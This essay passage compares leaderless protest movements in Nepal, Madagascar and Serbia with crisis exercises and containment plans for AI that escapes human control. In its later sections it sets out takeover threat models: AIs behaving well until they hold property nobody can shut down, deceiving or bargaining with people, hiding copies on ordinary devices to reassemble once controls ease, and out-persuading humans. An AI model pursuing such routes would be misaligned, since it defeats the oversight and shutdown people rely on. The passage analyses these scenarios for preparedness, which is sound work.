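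Shah's record after eight months was mixed. His government met one of the protesters' main demands by arresting Oli and the former home minister Ramesh Lekhak, after an inquiry recommended investigating those responsible for the crackdown. Nepali Times' *100 Days of Balenism* described a public divided between those who found his decrees vengeful and authoritarian and those who thought he could do no wrong. In August, The Kathmandu Post's *Four and a half months on, Shah government faces questions over governance* (2026) reported accusations that he was bypassing institutions.

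His party also had no seats in the upper house or the provincial assemblies. Business Standard's *PM Balendra Shah's brief Delhi visit unfolds amid Nepal's domestic strains* described this as a serious obstacle. Until the upper-house elections of 2028, only reforms that other parties accept are likely to become law. The same report noted that corruption cases against the RSP's own chairman, Rabi Lamichhane, were not progressing. A crowd had freed him from prison during the uprising.

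### Madagascar: an army that joined the protest and kept power

Protests against power cuts and water shortages began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025. The organisers called themselves Gen Z and had no recognised leader. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government within days and later offered a national dialogue, but the protesters refused to take part and demanded his resignation.

On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an elite unit, joined the protesters and said they would not shoot at them. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. He left the country on a French military aircraft, and 130 of the 131 deputies who voted supported removing him. Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT then took power, promising to govern with civilians and organise elections. The protests had lasted three weeks, and at least 22 people had died.

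In *Madagascar's Gen Z revolution banished authoritarian rule*, the civil society activist Rakotoarison described how opportunists and even controversial politicians claimed to belong to Gen Z once there were government posts to fill, and asked for a share. The founders distanced themselves from the wider collective, which broke up into ordinary associations. The original group kept issuing statements, but fewer people listened. Madagascar's protesters had little say over who represented them in the new order. They had no list of coordinators like the one Bangladesh's students published before their government fell, which let officials there tell who belonged.

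In January 2026, Rakotoarison was still fairly hopeful. The new government had begun prosecuting corrupt officials, and former political prisoners were free. But it had also given important posts to people with long ties to Rajoelina and his financial backers. By July, Dhar wrote, Randrianirina was consolidating a military regime, arresting the movement's leaders and receiving Russian weapons. If Dhar is right, the protesters' most important ally became the main threat to what they had won, but he is a left-wing critic of military rule and gave few details of the arrests.

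Rakotoarison said the army's intervention secured the movement's victory. A committee of protesters could have presented their position to Randrianirina in October 2025, but it could not have made him hand over power.

### Serbia: how the student assemblies worked

In November 2024 the canopy of a newly renovated railway station in Novi Sad collapsed, eventually killing 16 people. Many Serbs blamed corruption. Students occupied their faculties and ran the occupations through assemblies called plenums. Only a faculty's own students could take part in its plenum, and they usually decided by simple majority on a show of hands. Working groups handled supplies, security and the press. Delegates carried each faculty's decisions to meetings with other faculties but could not change them, so a new proposal had to go back to the plenums. Different students spoke to reporters each time, which kept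 any of them from becoming the movement's leader.

Under this arrangement, unlike in Occupy's assembly, a small minority could not block a decision, and there was little argument about who could vote because the universities already had lists of enrolled students. Decisions were still slow because a national question had to pass through dozens of faculties.

At first the students refused to negotiate, so they did not need a negotiator. They told President Aleksandar Vučić that the constitution gave him no power over their demands, such as publishing the documents on the station's renovation and prosecuting people who had attacked protesters. Prime Minister Miloš Vučević resigned in January 2025. Háromszék's *Két út áll Szerbia előtt* (2025) reported that his immediate reason was an attack in Novi Sad, where members of his party had beaten students with baseball bats and seriously injured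 a young woman. His party stayed in power under a new prime minister, and the protests continued.

In May 2025 the students changed their strategy and demanded an early parliamentary election. They also began preparing a list of candidates, most of whom were not students. They thus avoided a tactical freeze, and by then they had practised making decisions together for about six months.

### Vučić's resignation and the election of October 2026

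Vučić announced in June 2026 that he would resign, but he did not do so until 27 September. Associated Press' *Serbia’s President Vucic says he’ll resign within weeks, amid student protests* (2026) covered the announcement, which opened the way to the early election the students had been demanding for over a year.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Serbia's populist President Vucic resigns to run for prime minister* (2026), Vučić stepped down to lead his Serbian Progressive Party (SNS) into an election on 25 October and become prime minister, formally the more powerful office. His term would have ended the following May, and the constitution barred him from a third term. The students had obtained the early election they wanted, but the resignation was also a way for Vučić to stay in power. He also pardoned 12 students and activists accused of trying to overthrow the constitutional order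 and 11 people responsible for attacks on students.

Most of the opposition parties in parliament decided not to run. The Democratic Party, the Green-Left Front and a centre-right coalition, which had held 37 of the 250 seats between them, asked their supporters to vote for the Student List instead, according to Enikos' *Σερβία* (2026). Egypt's two reformist candidates failed to make a similar bargain in 2012. The Serbian parties could make theirs without a student leader to negotiate with because they only had to withdraw.

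Turnout in Serbia's election was close to 70 per cent, the highest since the breakup of Yugoslavia, according to CNA's *Serbia's Vucic concedes defeat in historic election win for student protest movement*. The Student List won 53 per cent of the vote and 140 seats, enough to govern alone. Vučić's SNS won 39 per cent and 103 seats, and parties representing ethnic minorities won the other seven, according to Le360's *Serbie*. Vučić conceded that night. The students won even though observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe raised concerns about the misuse of public resources and pressure on voters, according to Qazinform's *Serbia's student movement defeats Vučić's party*.

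### Choosing a government by plenum

The Student List had 250 candidates, including professors, actors and farmers, and most voters had never heard of them. RFE/RL's *Who's In Charge?* observed that the list had deliberately avoided having a clear leader. This may have made the list harder for Vučić to attack, but people voted without knowing who would become prime minister.

Parliament first met on 17 November, and the new majority had 90 days to form a government. The students decided that the prime minister must come from the Student List and that the plenums of almost 100 faculties would vote on the candidates in several rounds. tportal's *Studentski plenum izbacio iz utrke glavnog favorita za novog premijera Srbije* described the main exclusion rule, under which a candidate dropped out if more votes had favoured a veto than opposed it in an earlier national vetting. Blocking a candidate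 therefore took a majority of those votes, whereas a small minority could block in Occupy's assembly.

According to unofficial information from the Belgrade newspaper *Danas*, this rule excluded Dejan Šoškić, a former central bank governor whom many had expected to win, and Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade. On 4 December the movement announced that it had narrowed the choice to four members of parliament and would name one within seven to ten days (Oslobođenje, *Četvero poslanika Studentske liste u trci za mandatara Vlade Srbije*, 2026).

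Almost six weeks after the election, Serbia still had no new government, and a caretaker cabinet from Vučić's party remained in office. The delay was well within the legal limit, so it is not evidence of a tactical freeze. But the procedure left the defeated party in control of the ministries in the meantime. A prime minister will also face many decisions that cannot wait for a hundred assemblies.

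The plenums also raise a question of accountability. More than half the voters had chosen the Student List, but most of them were not students and so could not vote in a plenum. Le360 reported that the student who announced the movement's presidential candidate, the chemistry professor Radomir Saičić, remained anonymous. Anonymity protects protesters from the police, but it is harder to justify for people who are choosing a government. Freeman's complaint about informal leaders could apply to students who influence a cabinet without holding office.

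The presidential election was due on 27 December. Associated Press' *Serbia’s student movement formally nominates chemistry professor for upcoming presidential vote* said Saičić had no real challenger. Vučić had accused the winners of "revolutionary terror" after a surge in detentions of officials and police officers suspected of abusing their positions. Associated Press' *Serbia's student movement proposes a chemistry professor for presidency* noted that Vučić's party's government was still technically in control.

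### Whether a body able to bargain helped movements keep more

| Country | Who could speak for the protesters | What they won | Who held power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | A published list of coordinators, later a party | Hasina's removal, Yunus as interim leader, two cabinet posts | The BNP, after the election of February 2026 |
| Kenya | Nobody, by choice | Withdrawal of the 2024 finance bill | Ruto, still president in July 2026 |
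| Nepal | Representatives of an online server, for one decision | Oli's resignation, Karki as interim leader, an early election | Shah and the RSP, in office in November 2026 |
| Madagascar | Nobody, with rival claimants later | Rajoelina's removal, some corruption cases | Randrianirina's military government, as of July 2026 |
| Serbia | Plenums and their delegates, later an electoral list | An early election and a majority in parliament | A caretaker SNS cabinet in early December 2026, with the Student List due to replace it |

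When governments fell, the movements that could propose a new leader gained more than the one that could not. Bangladesh's coordinators and Nepal's Discord users both obtained a civilian interim leader within days, while in Madagascar, where the protesters could not propose anyone, a colonel took power. Kenya's movement is harder to compare because its government did not fall.

Being able to bargain did not make a movement able to win elections. Bangladesh's students were good at bargaining but poor at winning elections. Serbia's students won a majority without ever negotiating a settlement with Vučić. Voting systems explain part of the difference. Serbia fills all its parliamentary seats from national lists in proportion to votes, so the students could win without a well-known candidate in each town.

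Timing probably also mattered, since the unity that Beissinger saw in urban revolts often fades after the ruler is gone. Serbia's students faced the voters while Vučić was still trying to stay in power, so anyone who wanted him out had a reason to support them. Bangladesh voted eighteen months after Hasina fled, and her party could not take part. Voters there did not need the students to keep her out and were free to choose the party they thought could govern. The Serbian coalition has yet to face the hardest test, staying together without a common opponent.

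Differences in how the armies behaved could explain much of the pattern. Bangladesh's army stopped protecting Hasina and accepted a civilian successor. Nepal's army asked the protesters to nominate an interim leader and then returned to its barracks. In Madagascar the soldiers who had protected the protesters took power, in Kenya the army backed up the police, and in Serbia it stayed out of the dispute. Even a movement with a well-run committee might have lost to Randrianirina in Madagascar, and Nepal's hurried online vote might have had no effect if Sigdel, the army chief, had wanted to rule.

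Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the army, the voting system, established rival parties and the movement's own structure. These cases are also among the most successful of their kind. Youth protests in Indonesia and Morocco in 2025 did not bring down their governments, and including more such movements could change the comparison. Later events can also change it. When Dhar wrote in July 2026 that young protesters had almost nowhere taken power after bringing down a government, Serbia's students had not yet won their election.

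## Crisis exercises and response plans for AI outside human control

People under attack by an AI might not know at first who was attacking them, unlike the protesters in Dhaka and Belgrade, who knew which government they were facing. RAND has run exercises on how officials would respond to an attack while unsure who the attacker was.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such exercise, which RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. They acted as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last run had government experience, but only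 one of the 12 in the third run did.

In the first turn, players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were being reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that AI agents, programs that act on their own, had carried out the attack. The agents were outside anyone's control, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

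### Incompatible responses to the same attack

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

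| Response | If China attacked | If terrorists attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise forces against China | Players thought it necessary | Drives away a useful partner | Drives away an essential partner |
| Work closely with China | Conflicts with the military response | Helps build a coalition | Players thought it vital |
| Protect infrastructure and military communications | Useful | Useful | Useful |

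The United States could not do the first two at once, so the players had to agree on the cause before they could agree on a decisive response. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. A group that cannot tell who is attacking may therefore act too late or too early.

This is a problem for Beam's idea that people who share an outlook will respond to events in similar ways without a headquarters. The players had heard the same briefing and could talk face to face, advantages that scattered cells would lack. They still favoured conflicting responses because they had different beliefs about what had happened.

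Players also discussed "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was to blame. Smith and colleagues list three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles

Separate groups can take many of these steps without agreeing on the cause. A water company can disconnect its pumps from the internet even if the power company next door has a different theory about the attack. But a country cannot let each region decide whether to threaten China or ask it for help. That choice requires someone who can commit everybody, so it is much harder for a leaderless group.

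The term "no-regret" is also a little too strong. Isolating a data centre could cut a hospital off from its patients' records, which would be just as harmful whoever had launched the attack.

### Doubts about shutting systems down

Players in every run doubted that the government could turn off the machines on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable. When they tried to decide what to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which was not detailed enough. They also wanted to know what harm a shutdown would do to the economy and ordinary life.

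Private companies make and run most of these machines, and some of those companies are abroad, so the government would need their cooperation at very short notice. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an attacker who controlled the software could disable any switch that relied on it. In the two runs where players discussed how to introduce such switches, they raised concerns about security and civil rights.

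By the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area and could also destroy equipment the defenders needed.

All of this required coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they could not rely on ordinary channels. Every group wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis so both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

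### Whether the public should act on its own

Two of the four groups discussed what the public would do. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent panic. Once they knew about the rogue AI, they also considered how people might act on their own.

Some players thought the threat was serious enough to justify a kind of civil defence, in which civilians might destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes could make the damage worse by wrecking equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached a consensus. They agreed only that the government would need to communicate well, whichever policy it chose.

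Hong Kong's protesters faced a similar difficulty. Local initiative is valuable when orders cannot get through, but people who have acted without orders may not stop when asked. If a town destroys its mobile phone masts to keep the AI out, engineers in the next town may be unable to tell people there that they have found a safer method. The players did not work out which machines civilians could safely disable and which they should leave alone, but a government could publish such a list in advance.

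### Thresholds and trusted voices

Governments may know what is causing a crisis and still respond slowly. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safety constraints, and the governments lost most of their leverage.

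These players had no agreed threshold for calling the situation a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about how serious the attacks were when they could have been responding. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Players found warnings that gave specific, practical information to the people most at risk more useful than general alerts or silence.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, had found the same gap outside the exercises. Governments, developers and others lacked a common framework for analysing loss of control and a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition, criteria for detecting such incidents, and escalation procedures that AI developers would rehearse regularly. They also warned that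 containment might fail if an AI gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed.

When a group agrees on a threshold in advance, its members only have to settle whether it has been reached. The villages in the valley could agree, for example, that if three of them lose all contact within a day, the rest will hide their food stores. They might still argue over whether the third village had really lost contact, but they would already have decided what to do if it had.

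Many of the people who would have to act are outside government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what businesses and civil society could do about the risks of very powerful AI. It draws on a review of existing research, interviews with people in both sectors and observations from five RAND exercises.

Their recommendations for businesses are mostly about preparation. Even a small company that uses AI could name an executive responsible for it, keep a list of where it uses AI, and have a procedure for humans to override consequential decisions. Larger developers and operators could set up formal routes for reporting problems upwards. A list of AI uses would partly meet the need that the Robot Insurgency players identified, because a company can't quickly switch off a system it doesn't know it has.

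Cibralic and colleagues recommended that unions, employers, professional bodies and community organisations strengthen local resilience and provide credible information about AI's risks and benefits. The advice makes sense because people may believe a union representative or a doctor they know when they would doubt an official announcement. Tunisia's UGTT had this kind of trust from its members. However, the recommendation covers disruptions in which these organisations still function, and it does not show that people would believe them during an attack. Knowing the person would also offer little protection if an AI could imitate their voice over the phone.

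### Gruetzemacher's plan for containment

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tried to organise the possible responses into a single framework. He first separated cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is "impossible". The first kind requires a plan to contain the AI, remove the threat and recover. No response plan can help with the second kind, so the only useful work is to make such cases less likely.

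One of his examples is a robot whose hardware stops it from working unless it regularly receives a cryptographic authorisation from equipment that humans control. Another is a physical shutdown for power stations that nobody can bypass through a computer. Measures like these might turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one.

The distinction is useful for planning but hard to apply during an attack. People who have lost power and communications may be unable to tell which kind of case they are in. If they wrongly decide that recovery is impossible, they may abandon efforts that would have led to it. Whether survivors could ever prevail against a very capable AI is a separate dispute.

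Gruetzemacher then divided the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial ones. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can supervise them. He recommended handling accidents with circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. In adversarial cases, an AI intentionally works against human control. He recommended escalation for these cases, with officials authorising each step and keeping it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He also divided the measures into three classes by severity.

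| Class | Against an adversarial AI | After an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and points at which a human must approve |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns and network cuts across a country |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in many countries at once |

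The choice between circuit breakers and escalation depends on diagnosing whether an incident is an accident or the work of an adversarial AI. The choice between mobilising against China and working with it also depended on a diagnosis. Someone who mistakes an adversarial AI for an accident may reset the system while the AI is waiting for a reset. Gruetzemacher acknowledged that telling the two apart was very important and that he had not explained how to do it.

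He also argued that officials should use each class of measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage from the measure itself. This becomes a gamble if they are unsure whether the threat is real. Suppose that shutting off the power would certainly stop an AI attack and would do a tenth as much harm as the attack. On a simple calculation of expected harm, the shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of a real attack is above 10 per cent. Two officials who agree about everything else would therefore make opposite decisions if one put the chance at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent.

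Gruetzemacher set a much stricter standard for Class 2 measures, which he would reserve for threats that officials have verified with extremely high confidence. He recognised that officials might not be able to verify a threat quickly.

### Standing orders and continuity of government

Gruetzemacher suggested that operators may need instructions to shut infrastructure down by default if they cannot reach whoever controls it. Like the villagers' agreement to meet at the mill, such standing orders work even when no message gets through. But following them by mistake could do far more harm than a needless walk to the mill, because shutting off a region's power could kill people.

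False alarms would be common if the rule were too simple. Suppose 100 power operators have orders to shut down after two days without contact, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any year of losing contact that long for an ordinary reason. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Requiring three particular operators to lose contact at the same time would make a mistake by that group far less likely, but a single storm could still cut off all three. Gruetzemacher thought automatic circuit breakers were generally unsuitable for the most severe measures because of the harm false alarms could do.

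As with the Iranian missile crews, somebody also needs a reliable way to cancel standing orders. For power operators, the safest method might be a visit from someone they know who carries half of a code agreed on before the crisis. That would be slow, but it would not depend on a network the AI might control.

Continuity of government, the arrangements that keep public authority working through a disaster, would give operators someone whose orders they could recognise. Gruetzemacher thought officials would be more willing to order drastic shutdowns if they knew that institutions and food supplies could survive them. He was sceptical that existing plans were good enough, and said little about how they should work. Solidarity and the German army suggest that a list of successors is a good start, provided people outside the capital know the list and can check who is using it.

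He also wanted to judge a recovery by more than its speed. He would consider it inadequate if a government restored electricity but left authority with a few people and closed off future choices. Without this standard, emergency powers could outlast the emergency, much as Madagascar's soldiers kept the power they had taken.

### Containment across borders

Shutting down an AI in one country would not contain it if it were also running in others. Gruetzemacher did not discuss international coordination and called this omission one of the framework's most significant limitations. He wrote that a single government could not deal with a major incident of this kind without getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

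Countries would also have to keep the measures in place together. Gruetzemacher described an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices and leaves behind a program that monitors news and messages. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their controls, it reassembles the AI. Each country would want to restore its networks as soon as possible, but a country that did so too early could undo everyone else's sacrifices. The agreement would have to last through weeks or months of hardship, during which the AI might seem to be gone.

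Michael Vermeer, who helped write the Robot Insurgency report, has analysed several technical options for stopping a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher summarises them, and they differ greatly in how many people would have to cooperate:

- Shutting down the whole internet. Vermeer considered this particularly difficult. Network operators in nearly every country would have to act, and success would remove the channel through which most of them normally coordinate. A partial shutdown would be easier but would probably let the AI keep spreading.
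- Releasing another AI to hunt the rogue one. A single developer might be able to build it, but Gruetzemacher thought it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Defenders elsewhere would have to know which AI was on their side, and then trust it.
- Filling computer systems with "digital vermin", programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing resources. They might slow it down or help people find it, though Vermeer was unsure they could compete. Operators would need warning, because a sudden loss of computing power could look like another attack.
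- Exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse. One nuclear-armed state could do this without anyone's consent. Other nuclear powers would have to believe that it was not the start of a war, and they might have only minutes to decide.

The last option needs the least agreement beforehand and does the most harm to people who never agreed to it. Without shared decision-making, everyone may be paralysed, or the most drastic choice may be left to whoever can act alone.

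### How much the exercises can establish

In October 2025, RAND researcher Rich Girven described the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". By then his team had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. But the Robot Insurgency findings come from four runs, and the organisers changed the scenario slightly between them.

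The main finding may partly reflect how RAND designed the exercise. The briefing left the attacker's identity open and the organisers invited players to discuss who was responsible, so it is not surprising that players considered this important. The finding that different suspects required incompatible responses is more informative, because the players had to explain why they could not pursue both. To measure how much the uncertainty slowed or distorted decisions, RAND would need to tell some randomly chosen groups the cause at the start and compare them with the rest. Smith and colleagues suggested giving players better means of attribution in future runs, which would be a step towards this.

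The results were also opinions. RAND analysts identified the main issues from their own observations and session notes. When players said that a back channel to China would help, nobody tested whether China would answer. The players recommended actions to an imaginary president and did not have to get a power company to obey or deal with the consequences if it refused. Those who had held senior posts probably knew better what was practical, but none of them had experienced this kind of attack.

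The players were also told the cause in the second turn. Real attackers might leave false evidence, and an AI could send different evidence to different governments. The exercise therefore shows little about how people would reach agreement if they never learned the cause.

The players also began with an intact government. They had a president to advise, a facilitator to keep the discussion moving, and a briefing that everyone knew the others had heard. Scattered survivors might have none of these, and no exercise described here directly tested people in that position. A closer test would put small groups in separate rooms, lose or forge some of their messages, and remove their most experienced members partway through. The groups would then have to agree on a joint action that required sacrifices and continue it for several rounds after it seemed safe to stop.

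## Whether the evidence carries over to survivors facing an AI

No exercise has tested scattered survivors, so any forecast about them must rely on evidence from protest movements, armed groups and laboratory experiments. How much of that evidence applies depends on what the survivors are trying to do and whether the AI needs anything from them. Researchers disagree about whether survivors could affect the outcome.

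### Whether survivors would have a chance

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they worked together. He imagined an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Because developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that whoever developed the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

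Karnofsky agreed that switching off the computers would hinder the AIs, especially while most of their servers were in a few places. So in his scenario, the AIs behave well until they control property that nobody can easily shut down. They get it by deceiving, threatening or bargaining with people who rent it for them. He compared this to a revolution, in which rebels avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they can act together.

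The argument assumes that the AIs share a goal and cooperate. When a commenter asked why they would, Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that it seemed reasonably likely if developers had built them all by very similar methods. The commenter also argued that, as in a revolution, people who saw a takeover coming would have a reason to start fighting. They would have more reason to unite than the sides in a civil war, because nearly everyone stood to lose. But the commenter did not consider this a strong objection, since humanity has a mixed record of cooperating on global problems.

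Leavitt's experiments support that caution. The members of his circle groups were all trying to find the same answer, but they never got organised. People with a common enemy share an aim, but they still need a procedure for changing methods or making agreements. Some might not share the aim, because the AIs could promise them good treatment in return for help.

Other writers doubt that an AI could kill everyone. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who said this doubt was perhaps the most common argument there against extinction. The contest counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Forecasters pointed to people in remote and harsh places, whom an AI might not bother to hunt down. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer wrote that even if an AI fired all of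 the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the species.

AISafety.info replies that surviving the attack is not enough, because an AI that controlled the world could keep expanding its industry until factories, power plants and waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. The forecasters' argument also has a weakness, since the AI would leave remote groups alone only as long as they never started rebuilding civilisation.

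Whether an AI would destroy the survivors' surroundings depends partly on what it wants. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use. An AI with even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore preserve it, unless the AI was so impatient that it would not accept even a month's delay. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI might be impatient because it could burn living things for energy to speed up its other projects.

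If an AI has won completely, how the survivors organise will make little difference. AISafety.info also allows for an AI that tries to take over "but is stopped partway through". The evidence about movements is relevant mainly to that case, in which the AI has done terrible damage but people can still defeat or contain it.

### Five tasks for scattered groups

Survivors facing an AI would have to stay alive while dispersed, resist locally, act at the same moment in many places, make or refuse a bargain, and rebuild a common authority. Scattered groups are much better suited to some of these tasks than to others.

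Survivors without leaders could probably stay alive for a while. The first intifada's local committees kept places under curfew supplied without waiting for orders. But those committees could draw on an economy outside the curfew. Isolated groups that depend only on themselves will fail one by one. Suppose there are forty groups, and each has a 70 per cent chance of lasting through any given year, independently of the others. On average, about 28 will be left after one year and about one after ten, when there is a 32 per cent chance that none is left. Groups that can share food, medicine and skilled people should do better, so long-term survival also requires cooperation.

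Scattered groups could also resist locally. Hong Kong's protesters invented new tactics for months without a leader, and Gerlach and Hine found that movements made up of many groups try many methods. But such groups are hard to control. Abrahms and Potter found that armed groups attacked civilians more when their leaders could not direct them. Among survivors fighting an AI, one group might destroy a telephone exchange or substation that another needs. Some players in RAND's exercises had a similar fear about vigilantes. Local resistance therefore works best when groups have agreed beforehand on what they will not attack.

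Acting at the same moment is harder. A date fixed in advance works without messages, and Friday prayers gave Cairo's protesters a known time and place while the phones were down. But groups that cannot communicate cannot call the action off if the enemy learns the date. They also need to divide the work. Suppose an AI is running in forty data centres and will recover if even one stays on. If one group attacks the power supply of each, and each group has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all forty succeed is only about 1.5 per cent. With three independent groups for each data centre, the chance rises to 96 per cent, but somebody has to assign those 120 groups to their targets. If they chose at random, they would leave about two data centres untouched on average. If each chose the nearest, they might all ignore the most remote one.

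Scattered groups of survivors cannot easily accept an offer that binds them all, as the collapse of the promise over Hong Kong's Tolo Highway illustrates. Kenya's organisers valued this as a protection against bribery, but it works only if the opponent needs a deal with the whole movement. An AI that needs only one landlord to house its servers, or one engineer to open a door, can approach people separately, and scattered groups have no common way to discover or discourage many small betrayals.

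Rebuilding a common authority is the task scattered groups are least able to manage from nothing. Solidarity's survivors needed four months to agree on a national leadership, even though members already knew their elected officers. Tunisia's settlement relied on a trade union federation and other organisations that existed before the uprising. Groups with a list of members, rules of succession and a way to verify messages would have a much better chance, and the mathematics of Byzantine agreement shows that they would not need a commander. But the new authority might be fake. In Poland, the police themselves ran the fifth leadership of the WiN underground, and an AI could try something similar with a council whose members communicate only online.

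### Where the comparison with protest breaks down

Most of the movements in the case histories had leverage because their opponents needed people. Sheikh Hasina fell when Bangladesh's army stopped protecting her, and Madagascar's president lost power after soldiers refused to shoot at protesters. An AI that controlled its own weapons would have no soldiers who might change sides. It would also not face elections and might not care what the public thought of it. Of the three capacities in Tufekci's theory, only the ability to disrupt would clearly still matter.

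The AI might not want to negotiate. Poland's government agreed to talks during a wave of strikes that it wanted to end. If survivors had nothing the AI wanted, being able to make a binding agreement with it would be useless, although they would still need agreements with one another. They would then no longer have to choose between a form of organisation that survives and one that can bargain with the enemy.

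An AI may, however, depend on things that people control. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and electric power as the infrastructure an advanced AI needs. He thinks it would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to keep it running in one region. As long as people still run power stations, make computer chips and repair machines, they can refuse to work, as strikers do. The human allies in Karnofsky's scenario also suggest this dependence.

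This leverage would shrink as robots took over the work, and an AI that could plan ahead would have a reason to wait until they had. Using the leverage would also hurt the people using it. Strikers at a tyre factory can live without new tyres for a few months, but engineers who shut down a power station may cut off their own town's water and their hospital's power. Survivors would need to know how long they could last without power, and whether the AI could last longer.

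The opponents in the case histories also had less control over what people heard than an AI might have. Egypt's government shut down the phones and the internet. An AI might instead leave the phones working and send each person a convincing message in a friend's voice. When rival versions of a leaflet circulated in the first intifada, readers could compare them and ask local activists which one to follow. People who receive different private messages may not discover that the messages conflict.

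An AI's speed makes this worse. The crowd in Gezi Park spent about nine hours discussing one offer, and an AI could revise an offer many times in that period. Survivors could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which channels they will accept as valid, how long an offer must stay open and what they will do if they hear nothing. These rules would protect them from being rushed but would also slow their response to real danger.

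Engineers might be able to make an AI more dependent on people. Gruetzemacher describes work by Vermeer and his colleague Heitzenrater on security measures that rely on physical and mathematical limits. These measures are meant to leave even a very capable AI with only methods that often fail or get noticed, such as persuading humans. They would provide less safety if the AI were very persuasive.

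### What experiments show about AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance, and who could win prizes of up to £1,000.

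The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

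The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Short notes carried by hand might therefore remove much of an AI's advantage and make survivors harder for it to reach. This is an inference from typed conversations, and nobody has tested it with couriers.

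The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Warnings may help a little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them reduces its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which only labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Neither warning would help someone who thought they were talking to a neighbour.

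The experiments were very different from a takeover. The participants had agreed to take part, the persuaders were strangers to them, and nobody asked them to surrender or betray their friends. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues say the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. They did not test whether an AI can gain people's trust by imitating someone they trust.

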